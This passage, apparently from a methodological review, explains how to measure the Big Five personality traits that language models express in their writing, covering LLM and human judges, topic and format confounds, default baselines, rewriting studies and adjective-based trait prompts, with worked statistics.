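(Ranges run from the worst trait to the best.)

The interview results seem to strongly favour training a scorer over prompting one. Without training, GPT-5 mini's scores were almost unrelated to the speakers' own. After fine-tuning on four fifths of the data, GPT-4.1 mini reached 0.72 for conscientiousness and 0.63 for agreeableness on the remaining fifth, though it did not learn to score openness. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments* likewise found that untrained language models did worst and that accuracy rose with customisation.

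But the 518 people came from five separate studies, of firefighters, patients with multiple sclerosis, injured adults, students and local residents, and the interview questions differed between studies. A model could do well by recognising that someone is a firefighter and predicting the average firefighter's scores. The questionnaire had only ten items, with an alpha of at most 0.69, which makes a correlation of 0.72 surprisingly high. Accuracy within each group would show how much of the correlation reflects individual personality. The poor result for prompting is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from GPT-5 mini, a small model from August 2025.

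The life stories are the closest match to this task because a model wrote them from a personality description. Wigler and colleagues took real people's test results, had Claude Opus 4.6 turn each set into a 1,000-word character description, and had GPT-4.1 answer a long life-story interview as that character. A judge that saw only the answers recovered the original scores with an average correlation of 0.75. This shows that judges can detect a personality that a detailed prompt has put into a text, but it doesn't show that they can detect one in ordinary writing. The correlations were between 0.05 and 0.42 when the source was the same people's real three-minute conversations.

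LLM judges also have biases. GPT-4o rated the student essayists' neuroticism at 0.38 on average, on a scale with a maximum of 0.5, while the students' own answers averaged −0.01. Its stated confidence was not a reliable guide to accuracy, since it was 0.79 for openness in the tweets, where the scores were unrelated to the writers' own answers. Two judges can also share a bias. Wigler and colleagues found that the errors of two scorers from different companies followed almost the same pattern, with a correlation of 0.994, so a second LLM judge is not an independent check.

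Agreement between judges on emotional tone depends on the format. Three models rated ten features, including valence, from 1 to 5. The highest intraclass correlation between two models was 0.76 on sections of the life stories and 0.57 on the short conversations, where 1 would mean identical ratings. Wigler and colleagues also found that the stories of more emotional characters differed less in their average valence than in how much it varied from section to section, so keeping only the mean tone of a long text may discard the more informative measure.

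### Human readers

Human ratings measure expressed personality directly, but only roughly when there are just one or two readers. In *Can ChatGPT read who you are?* (Derner, Kučera and colleagues, 2023), 155 Czech speakers each wrote a job application, an invitation from a holiday, a complaint and an apology. GPT-3.5 and two trained readers, a woman of 65 and a man of 35, rated each writer's traits from the same instructions. GPT-3.5 was competitive with the readers at matching the writers' questionnaire scores, but it had a "positivity bias" on all five traits. GPT-4o had the opposite bias, rating the student essayists too negatively, so no single correction will suit every judge and every kind of text.

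With only two readers, one harsh rater can shift every score. The formula for averaging repeated reports also applies to readers' ratings. If any two readers' ratings correlate at 0.5, averaging three readers gives a reliability of 0.75, and averaging six gives 0.86. Readers should not know which model or prompt produced a text. Because readers tire and cost money, a sensible compromise is to have several people rate a sample of the texts and use an LLM judge for the rest only if its ratings agree with theirs on that sample.

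### Open answers instead of rating scales

In *LMLPA* (Language Model Linguistic Personality Assessment), Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2025) rewrote the 44 items of the Big Five Inventory as open questions about language. For example, "Is depressed, blue" became a question about the extent to which the model generates "text expressing sadness, hopelessness, or low energy". The model answers in one sentence that includes a frequency word, from "always" to "never", and a reason. A second model, GPT-4-Turbo in the main tests, then rates the answer from 1 to 5.

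The full sentence matters because the frequency word alone can be misleading. GPT-4-Turbo was asked how often its text could seem disrespectful. It answered "never" when the prompt listed the frequency words in one order, but when the order was reversed, it answered that it "always" strove to be respectful. A program that recorded only the keyword would have scored these similar answers as opposites.

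GPT-4-Turbo's ratings of 44 answers correlated at 0.83 to 0.88 with those of three people. Zheng and colleagues then reversed the rating scale and measured consistency with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The ordinary questionnaire scored 0.40 and LMLPA scored 0.88. This comparison slightly overstates LMLPA's advantage, because the reversal changed only the scale the rater used, not anything the answering model saw. Reversing the frequency words in the questions gave 0.73, still a clear improvement. The choice of rater also matters, since Llama 3 8B had a kappa of only 0.28.

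With 250 prompted characters as respondents, reliability (alpha) ranged from 0.87 to 0.94, though the answers pointed to four underlying dimensions rather than five. LMLPA is a steadier questionnaire, but it still relies on the model's description of itself, so a model's claim that it never writes anything dismissive doesn't show how it writes to a difficult customer.

### Mistaking the topic or format for the author

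The hypothetical classifier gave the bakery passage a neuroticism score of 0.68, but a lament contains words like "cried" and "afraid" whoever writes it. The main confound in scoring text is that the score reflects the author, the topic and the format together, and the score alone can't show how much each contributed.

Sotto Porat and Rabinovich chose examples to show that the classifier works, but the neuroticism scores in them differ by about 0.3 between topics and by less than 0.1 between authors writing on the same topic. For a post about memory loss after trauma, a person's reply scored 0.68, Claude Sonnet 4's 0.71 and Llama 3.3's 0.65. For a post about a simple Christmas, a person's reply scored 0.38, GPT-4.1's 0.36 and Qwen 2.5's 0.30. They also found that the human comments with the highest neuroticism scores came from forums on subjects such as obsessive-compulsive disorder and bipolar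 disorder, and took this as a sign that the scores were sound. That may be true for people, who choose the forums they join, but researchers choose which posts a language model replies to.

Format has similar effects. Haber compared blogs, forums and wikis inside one large company and found large differences in 10 of LIWC's 68 categories. When he added tweets and another company's emails, 54 categories differed. Trait scores calculated from those categories differ too, so an openness score that is high for Twitter would be low for a wiki. Some of this is because different people wrote each kind of text, but it is hard to believe that nearly all wiki editors are more open than nearly everyone on Twitter.

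One remedy is to give every model, or every format, the same facts about who died, what he baked and who is reading. If two models write a lament from the same facts and one scores higher, the topic can't be the reason. Harbison and Goel instead removed content after the texts were written. They kept punctuation, function words such as "the" and "I", and words for emotion and thinking, replaced everything else with underscores, and had the judges score the result. In students' introductions to their classmates, the correlation between judged and self-reported extraversion fell from 0.23 to 0.06 for GPT-4o-mini, so the judge had probably relied on the hobbies and social plans that students mentioned. In the essays, the correlation for agreeableness barely changed. Masking would not solve the problem with the bakery passage, because it would remove the bread and the shelves but leave "cried"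 and "afraid".

Telling the judge to ignore the topic is not enough either. When Harbison and Goel instructed GPT-4o-mini to focus on language, the share of its explanations that cited only language rose from 50 to 68 per cent. But the model gave explanations about language for wrong answers as well as right ones, and a model's stated reason may not be what determined the score.

Even when the content is held fixed, the format can affect trait scores. To account for this, the researcher needs human texts in the same formats, preferably on the same subject and of similar length. Suppose a model's condolence letters average 3.6 for neuroticism and its reviews average 2.4, a gap of 1.2 points. If people's condolence letters average 3.7 and their reviews 2.6, their gap is 1.1 points. People's writing then shifts nearly as much as the model's between the two formats, which leaves only 0.1 points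 to explain.

Using two measures that fail in different ways, such as LIWC and an LLM judge, also helps. If both show that a model's letters became more anxious, the result is less likely to come from a quirk of either method. However, both respond to sad words, so their agreement does little to show whether the sadness comes from the author or the occasion.

### Telling a shift from noise

Once the scores are in, the researcher has to decide whether a difference is large and whether it is real. The standardised difference, *d*, expresses size relative to the usual spread:

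*d* = (*M*₁ − *M*₂) / *s*

Cohen's *d* is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation within the groups. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. It is useful alongside significance tests because almost any difference is statistically significant in a big enough sample. Claude Sonnet 4's Reddit comments averaged 0.518 for neuroticism and people's averaged 0.512. With about ten thousand comments on each side, that difference is statistically significant, but *d* is only 0.07.

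When several things vary at once, omega squared estimates the share of the total variation that each one explains. In an invented experiment, a model writes about the bakery in two formats for two audiences, four times each, and readers score the extraversion of each text from 1 to 5.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to an adult | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
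| Letter to a child | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| Review for adults | 3.9 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Review for children | 3.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 3.6 |

The squared distances of the runs from their row's mean add up to 0.18 in each of the four rows, or 0.72 in total. Each row has four runs and therefore three degrees of freedom, which makes 12 overall. Dividing 0.72 by 12 gives a noise variance of 0.06 and a standard deviation of about 0.245.

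Next comes format. Letters average 2.8 and reviews 3.6, each 0.4 away from the overall mean of 3.2. Over 16 texts, that makes a sum of squares of 16 × 0.4², or 2.56. The audience averages are 3.1 and 3.3, which gives 16 × 0.1², or 0.16. Another 0.16 comes from the interaction, meaning that the audience matters for letters but not for reviews. The total is 3.60. The formula is:

ω² = (SS_effect − df_effect × MS_error) / (SS_total + MS_error)

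SS is a sum of squares, df is the degrees of freedom (1 for each effect here), and MS_error is the noise variance. The subtraction removes the contribution expected from chance alone. For format, ω² is (2.56 − 0.06) / (3.60 + 0.06), or 0.68.

| | Difference in points | *d* | ω² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | 0.8 | 3.3 | 0.68 |
| Audience | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.03 |
| Interaction | | | 0.03 |

The format effect is clear, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.53 to 1.07 points. The audience effect is uncertain because its interval, −0.07 to 0.47, includes zero. Its *d* of 0.8 counts as large, but only because scores vary so little between runs that a fifth of a point is large by comparison. Forty runs per row would narrow the interval to about 0.08 points either side of the estimate.

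Each run has to be a newly written text, because scoring one letter four times measures only the judge's consistency. Omega squared also depends on which contexts the researcher picked. Replacing the review with a party invitation would probably raise the share due to format without any change in the model. All 16 texts are about one baker, so to generalize about letters and reviews, the researcher would have to repeat the experiment with perhaps a dozen other subjects and check that the gap appears in most of them.

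## Recording how a model writes when no personality is requested

A score for a prompted personality is hard to interpret without a score for the same model unprompted. Suppose a researcher tells a model to be extremely agreeable, and readers rate its letter to a widow 4.6 for agreeableness on a scale of 1 to 5. If the model's letters score 4.4 without the instruction, the instruction added only 0.2 points. An instruction to be extremely disagreeable might lower the score to 1.8. Because the unprompted score could rise by only 0.6 points but fall by 3.4, the larger drop doesn't by itself show that the model is easier to make rude than kind.

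### Taking a baseline

A prompt for recording a model's default profile should only request a text and supply the facts, since even "you are a friendly assistant" describes a character. Chat apps are poorly suited to recording a baseline because they can add hidden instructions and carry over information from earlier conversations. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's published rules for its models now include a section on how to use memories and past chats. A tester can avoid most of this by using the model's API, with no standing instructions and a new conversation for every text. To judge the app itself, a tester should use the app with its memory off.

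The topics have to vary because the topic affects the scores. A reasonable design is to have the model write about twelve topics, each as a letter, a review and a note to a child, with ten runs of each combination, for a total of 360 texts per model.

It also helps to give the same tasks to three or four other models. Otherwise, a tester who finds that one model writes warm condolence letters can't tell whether the warmth is peculiar to that model or common among chatbots. If the tasks stay the same when trait prompts are added later, those prompts are the only difference in how the two sets of texts were produced.

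### Friendlier than Reddit

Sotto Porat and Rabinovich compared models with people. They collected 13,000 posts and more than 30,000 replies from 175 Reddit communities, keeping only replies of 100 to 300 words. They then had six models answer some of the same posts at two temperatures, or levels of randomness. Each model produced about 7,000 to 16,000 replies at each temperature, and the researchers ran their trait classifier on both the human and model replies.

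The table gives the gap between each model's average and the human average as a standardised difference, *d*, calculated from the reported means and standard deviations. Positive values mean the model scored higher than people.

| Model | Extraversion | Openness | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.01 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.07 | 0.29 | 0.63 | −0.22 |
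| GPT-4.1 mini | −0.12 | 0.43 | 0.93 | −0.33 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | −0.06 | 0.69 | 1.23 | −0.39 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.02 | 0.73 | 1.16 | −0.79 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.00 | 0.77 | 1.39 | −0.74 |

All six models scored higher on agreeableness than the people did. If Llama 3.3's scores follow a bell curve, about nine in ten of its comments scored above the average human comment. Many of the models' replies opened with lines like "I'm so glad you shared this". All the models except Claude Sonnet 4 also scored lower than the people on neuroticism.

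Sotto Porat and Rabinovich describe the models' openness as only slightly higher than people's, which fits the Claude and GPT models. For the three open models, though, the openness gap is about as large as the neuroticism gap, or larger. Sotto Porat and Rabinovich don't interpret conscientiousness because they consider it too hard to infer from text, so the table leaves it out. Mixtral's comments averaged 76 words and people's averaged 156, so some of the difference between Mixtral and people may come from length.

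Temperature made almost no difference to the averages. Runs at 0 and at 0.7 gave nearly the same profile for every model.

The prompt behind these figures told each model to "behave like several social media users" and to make the comments differ as if different people had written them, so the figures are not quite a default profile. Sotto Porat and Rabinovich acknowledge that this role may have biased the style. It arguably makes the agreeableness result more impressive, since the models were told to imitate Reddit users and still came out more agreeable than the real ones. But these averages are not a suitable baseline for measuring the effect of a trait prompt.

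### What a model changes in someone else's text

Researchers can also observe a model's habits by having it polish text that a person wrote. The topic, facts and opinions should stay the same, so each original text serves as the control for its rewrite.

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, used texts by people who had filled in psychological questionnaires, including 2,348 essays by writers with known Big Five scores. They trained classifiers to predict the writers' traits from the original texts, had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite the texts, and ran the classifiers on the rewritten versions. The prompts were neutral requests, such as to rephrase the text or correct its grammar.

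After GPT-3.5 rewrote the essays, the classifiers more often judged the writers to be low in extraversion (*d* = 0.52), high in agreeableness (0.27) and high in openness (0.21). The Reddit results show similar shifts in agreeableness and openness but no drop in extraversion, perhaps because replying to a stranger's post is a more sociable task than tidying up an essay.

There are reasons to be careful with these effects. Sourati and colleagues calculated them only for texts that the classifier had got right before the rewrite, so any change in a prediction was a change from right to wrong. Rewriting also weakened the cues to personality. Across the five traits, the classifiers' average F1, an accuracy score with a maximum of 1, fell from 0.658 to 0.602. Guessing would give 0.514, so the classifiers lost almost two fifths of their advantage over chance. A classifier that tends to predict "low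 extraversion" when the cues are weak would show a drop in extraversion even if the rewritten essays were only blander. The similar shifts found with the other two models and with different prompts don't rule this out.

The same rewrites also made authors look less empathetic on most empathy measures (*d* = 0.35), although concern for others is part of agreeableness. The agreeableness result therefore doesn't show added kindness. Politeness could explain both results, since a polite text can be impersonal.

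In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) tested newer models and had a better comparison. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students wrote essays for or against self-driving cars, received comments from an expert and revised their drafts. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same first drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, so they could compare each model's revision with the student's own.

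| Change from first draft | Students | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Positive words | Typically under 5% | Up 37 to 54% |
| Words associated with trust | Typically under 5% | Up 17 to 53% |
| Negative words | Typically under 5% | Up 24 to 38% |
| Pronouns | Typically under 5% | Down 40 to 60% |

(Models' figures are for general revisions. The emotion figures come from a word list.)

The percentages are relative, so an essay with four positive words per hundred would end up with about five and a half to six. A reader might not notice that in one essay but would probably notice it across fifty. Positive words increased most, but negative ones increased too, so the models made the essays more emotional overall. The shifts were larger when the models did not see the expert's comments.

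The edited text also loses about half its pronouns, which is a more visible change. In a student's description of a car journey, nouns and adjectives replace "I" and "we", making the text both more emotional and less personal. Pronouns still fell by 31 to 56 per cent when only minimal edits were requested. In a separate experiment with 100 participants, people who relied heavily on GPT-4o mini to write an essay on money and happiness also used about 50 per cent fewer pronouns than people who wrote alone.

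The rewrites also sometimes changed the content. One student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". Asked only to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku removed the "perhaps" and added that the country would be unready "until we can implement them efficiently". Trait scores from rewritten text can therefore reflect a change in opinion as well as style, so testers who use this method should compare some of the rewrites with the originals.

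Still, adding a rewriting task to a baseline takes little work. Scoring fifty letters written by people before and after a model corrects their grammar shows which way the model shifts the scores when it has been asked to leave the style alone.

### Why a narrow range is not a stable personality

Varadarajan and colleagues (2025), in *The Consistent Lack of Variance of Psychological Factors Expressed by LLMs and Spambots*, found that the traits automatic methods infer from machine text vary far less than those inferred from human text, and cluster around the profile of an average person. Sourati and colleagues found that style also varied less after models rewrote Reddit stories and research abstracts. The variance in writing complexity fell by 21 to 50 per cent in most combinations of model, prompt and text. The exceptions included Llama 3's grammar corrections to the abstracts, after which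 the variance rose, though not significantly.

A model's scores can vary less than those of a collection of human texts without its personality being unusually stable, because the human texts usually have many authors and the model's have only one. Studies of daily behaviour suggest that differences between people account for 20 to 40 per cent of the variation in how people behave from moment to moment. If so, one person's standard deviation is 77 to 89 per cent of the whole group's (√0.6 to √0.8). A model whose scores spread 80 per cent as widely as those of a thousand different people could therefore be about as changeable as one ordinary person. These figures are only a rough guide to text, since the studies used people's ratings of their own behaviour.

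A range much narrower than that would be odd in a person, because even people with stable traits adapt to the occasion. Here are invented average extraversion scores for human writers and two models.

| | Letter to the widow | Review of the loaf | Note to a child |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.6 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| Model P | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| Model Q | 2.8 | 4.0 | 3.4 |

P has a much narrower range than Q, but its letters are 0.4 points more outgoing than people's and its reviews are 0.7 points less outgoing. Q varies as much as people do and is always 0.2 points more outgoing. Q is the better candidate for a stable trait, because its letters can be used to predict its reviews. P may just have one way of writing. Five models in Meyer and colleagues' study were perfectly consistent in this sense, but giving the same answer to all 300 questionnaire items doesn't amount to having a personality.

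We can test whether P is able to vary by asking it to. If P scores 4.5 when told to write as a boisterous friend, it can vary but doesn't by default. If it stays near 3, either P can't vary or the scoring method can't detect the difference.

The Reddit comments provide some evidence here, because the prompt asked for variety. On extraversion, openness, agreeableness and neuroticism, the models' standard deviations at zero temperature were 6 to 32 per cent larger than people's. Sotto Porat and Rabinovich suggest that the models' training data covers a broader range of personalities than Reddit does. A more mundane explanation is that the classifier's scores depend on the topic, and because the posts came from 175 communities, differences between posts may account for much of the spread in both the models' and people's scores. Comparing several comments on the same post would show how much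 variety the models added.

Sotto Porat and Rabinovich also scored the same comments with a classifier that estimates how likely it is that a woman wrote a text. The models' averages ranged from 0.54 to 0.64, some above and some below people's average of 0.59. This time the models' scores varied less than people's, with a standard deviation 6 to 19 per cent smaller. Whether these models look more or less varied than people therefore depends on which attribute is measured.

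The narrow spread seems to be real when nobody asks for variety, but it probably reflects what the models do by default more than what they are able to do. Either way, it is weak evidence for a stable personality.

### Where the default comes from

A model's default traits may come from the text it was trained on. In *Experiences Build Characters*, Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026) made eleven copies of Llama 3 8B, a small base model. They trained each copy further on about 69 million tokens (words or parts of words) of a particular kind of text, such as court opinions, classic literature, or business emails mixed with online forums. They then gave every copy a Big Five questionnaire of about 1,000 items.

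The copy trained on court opinions scored 2.77 for openness, and the one trained on medical papers and Wikipedia scored 3.27. The copy trained on classic literature had the lowest neuroticism, at 2.75. Wang and colleagues conclude that the language of the training text causes these differences. They give the example of imperatives, or commands, causing extraversion.

The evidence for that is weak. Across the eleven copies, the correlation between the share of imperatives in the training text and the extraversion score is about −0.3, slightly opposite to the expected direction. The copy trained on the mathematics corpus, which had by far the most imperatives, scored a middling 2.99. All eleven copies scored lower on extraversion than the original model's 3.33, which suggests an effect of further training in general. Serapio-García and colleagues also found that base models are poorly suited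 to questionnaires, and most of the scores here are within a quarter of a point of the midpoint. Training text probably does affect how a model writes, but this experiment measured only how the copies answered a questionnaire.

The case for later training is stronger. The changes that Han and colleagues found in models' self-reports after instruction tuning nearly match the pattern in the Reddit comments, although the Reddit study used text rather than questionnaires. People who compare two replies may tend to prefer the warm, calm one, and training on those preferences would make such replies more likely everywhere. Sotto Porat and Rabinovich explain their results this way, and Wang and colleagues also attribute a uniform "helpful" persona to instruction tuning. Neither study tested this explanation, which would require scoring ordinary writing from the same model before and after preference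 training.

A shared cause of this kind would also explain why models from three companies all pushed the students' essays in the same direction. It would not explain why models differ between companies, which is most likely the result of deliberate design. According to Anthropic's *Alignment* page, its alignment team works "to develop and implement the ideal persona" for Claude. In January 2026 the company published *Claude's Constitution*, a long description of the intended character, which it calls a crucial part of the training process. In it, Askell and Carlsmith hope for traits including intellectual curiosity, warmth, playful wit and directness.

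They also say that Claude's character and values "should remain fundamentally stable" across creative writing, technical work and emotional conversations, while its tone can adapt, becoming more playful in casual talk and more precise in technical talk. They compare this to how people adjust their style to the listener without becoming someone else.

OpenAI makes a broadly similar division between values, which are meant to hold everywhere, and tone, which is largely up to the user, but it has less to say about manner. The October 2026 version of its Model Spec, which OpenAI introduced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, is built around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) notes that this version drops most of the earlier rules about style. According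 to Cornelißen, the style is now supposed to follow users' preferences more closely.

By either company's standard, the model should write a subdued letter to the widow and a brisk review of the loaf. It would fail if it praised the rye to the widow and called it stale in the review, because its honesty is supposed to stay constant. Big Five scores are not well suited to separating acceptable changes in tone from failures of character, because agreeableness covers both a gentle tone, which may change, and concern for other people, which should not. Someone checking a developer's claim about stable character would do better to score honesty and concern for others separately from warmth of tone.

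Both companies also admit that their models fall short of these descriptions. OpenAI writes that the models in its products "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". The documents can therefore suggest predictions to test, but they can't serve as a baseline.

Existing baselines go out of date quickly. The comparisons of model and human writing described above all used models from 2025 or earlier, and a company that lets users choose a model's style may well change the default style. Anyone testing a model released in 2026 should record its default profile directly, note the exact version and date, and record it again after an update.

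## Prompting a trait and measuring how far it moves

After recording a model's default profile, a tester can add a trait prompt to the same tasks and measure the change. The result depends on the model, the wording of the prompt, and whether the score comes from a questionnaire or a reader.

### From questionnaire items to adjectives

Early trait prompts borrowed their wording from personality tests. Caron and Srivastava (2022), in *Identifying and Manipulating the Personality Traits of Language Models*, turned a 50-item Big Five questionnaire into sentences with a gap, such as "I am ___ the life of the party". Two early language models, BERT and GPT-2, filled the gap with a word from "never" to "always". Caron and Srivastava then put one completed sentence in front of the other items. They expected "I am always the life of the party" to raise the extraversion score and the version with "never"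 to lower it. The correlation between the expected and actual changes was 0.40 for BERT and 0.54 for GPT-2.

Copying explains part of the correlations. The sentence in the prompt was also one of the ten items in the score, so a model could raise its score just by repeating "always". When Caron and Srivastava removed that item's contribution, the correlations fell to 0.25 and 0.40.

In the same year, Guangyuan Jiang and colleagues introduced the Machine Personality Inventory, in which a model rates each statement about itself by picking a lettered option from "very accurate" to "very inaccurate". Gupta and colleagues later tested ChatGPT with this format and two others, and the three formats produced very different results.

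Serapio-García and colleagues built their prompts from adjectives instead of test items. They started with 70 adjectives that the psychologist Lewis Goldberg had shown to mark the Big Five when people rate one another, arranged in opposite pairs such as "silent" and "talkative". A psychometrician added more for parts of the IPIP-NEO questionnaire that the list did not cover, bringing the total to 104 adjectives, or 52 pairs. Qualifiers turn each pair into a nine-level scale.

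| Level | Wording for one pair |
|---|---|
| 1 | extremely silent |
| 2 | very silent |
| 3 | silent |
| 4 | a bit silent |
| 5 | neither silent nor talkative |
| 6 | a bit talkative |
| 7 | talkative |
| 8 | very talkative |
| 9 | extremely talkative |

To build a prompt, the tester chooses a trait and a level, puts the same qualifier before every adjective for that trait, and adds the result to a short biography. The sample prompts for extraversion use seven pairs. With an invented biography, the lowest level looks like this:

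> For the following task, respond in a way that matches this description: "I keep two cats. My brother drives a bus. I'm extremely introverted, extremely unenergetic, extremely silent, extremely timid, extremely inactive, extremely unassertive, and extremely unadventurous."

The highest level keeps the biography and swaps the adjectives:

> For the following task, respond in a way that matches this description: "I keep two cats. My brother drives a bus. I'm extremely extraverted, extremely energetic, extremely talkative, extremely bold, extremely active, extremely assertive, and extremely adventurous."

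The task follows, whether that is a questionnaire item or a letter to Mr Harris's widow.

The adjectives are worth reading before use, because some may be unwanted. The list for low agreeableness includes "immoral" and "dishonest", and someone who only wants a brusque letter would do better to leave out "dishonest". The list for low openness includes "unintelligent" and "socially conservative".

### Why order is easier than distance

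Serapio-García and colleagues combined 45 trait descriptions (five traits at nine levels each) with the 50 biographies from their questionnaire tests. They gave 12 models the IPIP-NEO under all 2,250 combinations, changing only one trait at a time. They used the rank correlation between prompted level and score to check whether higher levels produced higher scores. They also measured the gap between the median scores at levels 1 and 9, which can be at most 4.00 because the scale runs from 1 to 5.

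| Model | Rank correlation | Gap, one trait prompted | Gap, all five prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 0.75 | 1.55 | 0.70 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 0.94 | 2.01 | 0.62 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | 0.97 | 3.02 | 2.38 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.95 | 3.14 | 1.33 |
| GPT-4o | 0.97 | 3.54 | At least 2.5 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.96 | 3.67 | 2.53 |

(Averages over the five traits.)

The average rank correlation was at least 0.80 in 11 of the 12 models, all but Llama 2-Chat 7B. The gaps varied much more across the models. Flan-PaLM 8B's scores followed the order of the levels almost as well as those of the 540-billion-parameter version, but they moved only slightly more than half as far.

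A rank correlation doesn't measure how far scores move. If a model's scores rose from 2.6 to 3.4 in nine equal steps, the correlation would be 1, although an "extremely extraverted" character would answer much like an average person. GPT-4o mini came close to this on openness, with a rank correlation of 0.97 but a median score of only 3.38 for the prompt for extremely high openness.

Reaching the ends of the scale is harder because every item has to get the most extreme answer. This is impossible for models that tend to agree with items, as the questionnaire studies found most do. Suppose a model's answers lean one point towards agreement wherever the scale leaves room. With a prompt for extreme extraversion, it rates forward items 5 and reversed items 2, which average 4.5 after flipping the reversed scores. With a prompt for extreme introversion, it rates forward items 2 and reversed items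 5, which average 1.5. The lean reduces the gap between the two prompts from 4.0 to 3.0 but doesn't change the order of the levels.

A tester who only needs one version of a chatbot to be livelier than another can rely on their order, but one who needs a character that readers will recognise as very lively should also check how far the prompt moved the trait.

### Prompting all five traits

Because a realistic character needs more than one trait, Serapio-García and colleagues wrote 32 profiles covering every combination of extremely high and extremely low on the five traits, and repeated the test with the same biographies. The gaps between high and low scores shrank in all the models in the table, to about two thirds of their earlier size in Flan-PaLM 540B and less than half in Llama 2-Chat 70B.

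Longer prompts are harder to follow, and many of the profiles are odd. A character high on both extraversion and neuroticism may have to be "extremely bold" and "extremely self-conscious" at once, which leaves no obvious answer to a questionnaire item about speaking in public. The models' scores also suggest that adjectives for one trait affected scores on the others. Llama 2-Chat 13B had a median neuroticism score of 1.70 when the prompts set only neuroticism, at its lowest level. The median rose to 3.79 when the prompts also set the other four traits to extremes, so characters described as extremely calm typically scored as anxious.

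Smaller side effects appeared even with one trait in the prompt. In a 62-billion-parameter version of Flan-PaLM, openness stayed near 3.00 whichever other trait the prompt described, but conscientiousness and neuroticism moved noticeably. All five traits are therefore worth scoring after any trait prompt, because a prompt that makes letters one point more outgoing but half a point more careless may not be an improvement.

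### Prompted traits in social media posts

Serapio-García and colleagues also tested whether the prompts changed what models write. They used the 2,250 single-trait descriptions to request social media posts from the largest model in each of four families, and scored the posts with Apply Magic Sauce, a program trained on people's status updates. The table gives the rank correlation between the trait level in the prompt and the posts' score for that trait.

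| Model | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Neuroticism | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.82 |

The models' questionnaire scores predicted the traits in their posts, with an average correlation of 0.67, compared with 0.38 in an earlier study of people. Serapio-García and colleagues take this as evidence that the questionnaire measures something real about the models' writing.

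The comparison with people favors the models, though, because the prompts were spread evenly from one extreme to the other, whereas most people score near the middle. A wider spread raises a correlation, just as it raises a questionnaire's reliability. If people's trait scores varied twice as much and everything else stayed the same, their correlation of 0.38 would become 0.63. The prompt also influences both the questionnaire answers and the posts, so the two should agree in any model that follows instructions.

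Some of the effect may come from the model repeating adjectives in the prompt. Serapio-García and colleagues chose social media posts partly because they expected models to reuse fewer of these adjectives there. But the most frequent words in Flan-PaLM's highly neurotic posts included "depressed" and "nervous", and those in its least neurotic posts included "happy", all of which are on the list of adjectives used for the prompts. The low-openness posts expressed conservative political views. Serapio-García and colleagues attributed this to possible bias in the training data, but a simpler explanation is that "socially conservative" is also on the list.

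A tester can check for this by deleting the prompt's adjectives and closely related words from the text and scoring it again. If the trait no longer shows up in the score, the model's text was mostly stating the trait outright.

### What human readers notice

In *PersonaLLM*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested whether people can recognise the personality that a prompt gives a virtual character. Their prompts were much shorter than the adjective lists, with only one description per trait, such as extroverted, antagonistic, conscientious, neurotic and open to experience. They created ten characters for each of the 32 trait combinations with both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, for 320 characters per model.

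Each character first answered the Big Five Inventory. The standardised difference, *d*, between characters assigned the high and low ends of a trait ranged from 1.56 to 7.81 for GPT-3.5 and from 4.22 to 6.30 for GPT-4. These differences are very large, since two bell curves overlap by less than 5 per cent at a *d* of 4.

Each character then wrote an 800-word personal story, with an instruction not to mention its traits. About 97 per cent of GPT-3.5's stories mentioned them anyway, as did 32 per cent of GPT-4's.

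Jiang and colleagues used LIWC to find which word categories went with each assigned trait, then compared these links with those in student essays used in many personality studies. As in the essays, neurotic characters used more anxiety words and extroverted ones used more positive words. Across the five traits, the essays had 135 significant links between a trait and a word category. GPT-4's stories reproduced 66 of them and GPT-3.5's reproduced 42. GPT-3.5 did better than GPT-4 on extraversion and agreeableness but matched only 3 of the 67 links for conscientiousness and openness.

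Some of the models' links between traits and writing looked like stereotypes. For example, conscientious characters wrote more about achievement, but conscientious students did not. Part of this mismatch may come from the task, though, because the students were writing down their passing thoughts.

Five people read each of 32 GPT-4 stories, one for each combination of traits, and rated the author's personality from 1 to 5. The stories were chosen from those that did not name the traits. Only some of the readers knew that an AI had written them.

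| Trait | Questionnaire *d*, GPT-4 | Readers' correlation with questionnaire, AI not disclosed | AI disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 5.47 | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Agreeableness | 4.22 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.39 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Neuroticism | 5.17 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Openness | 6.30 | 0.22 | Not significant |

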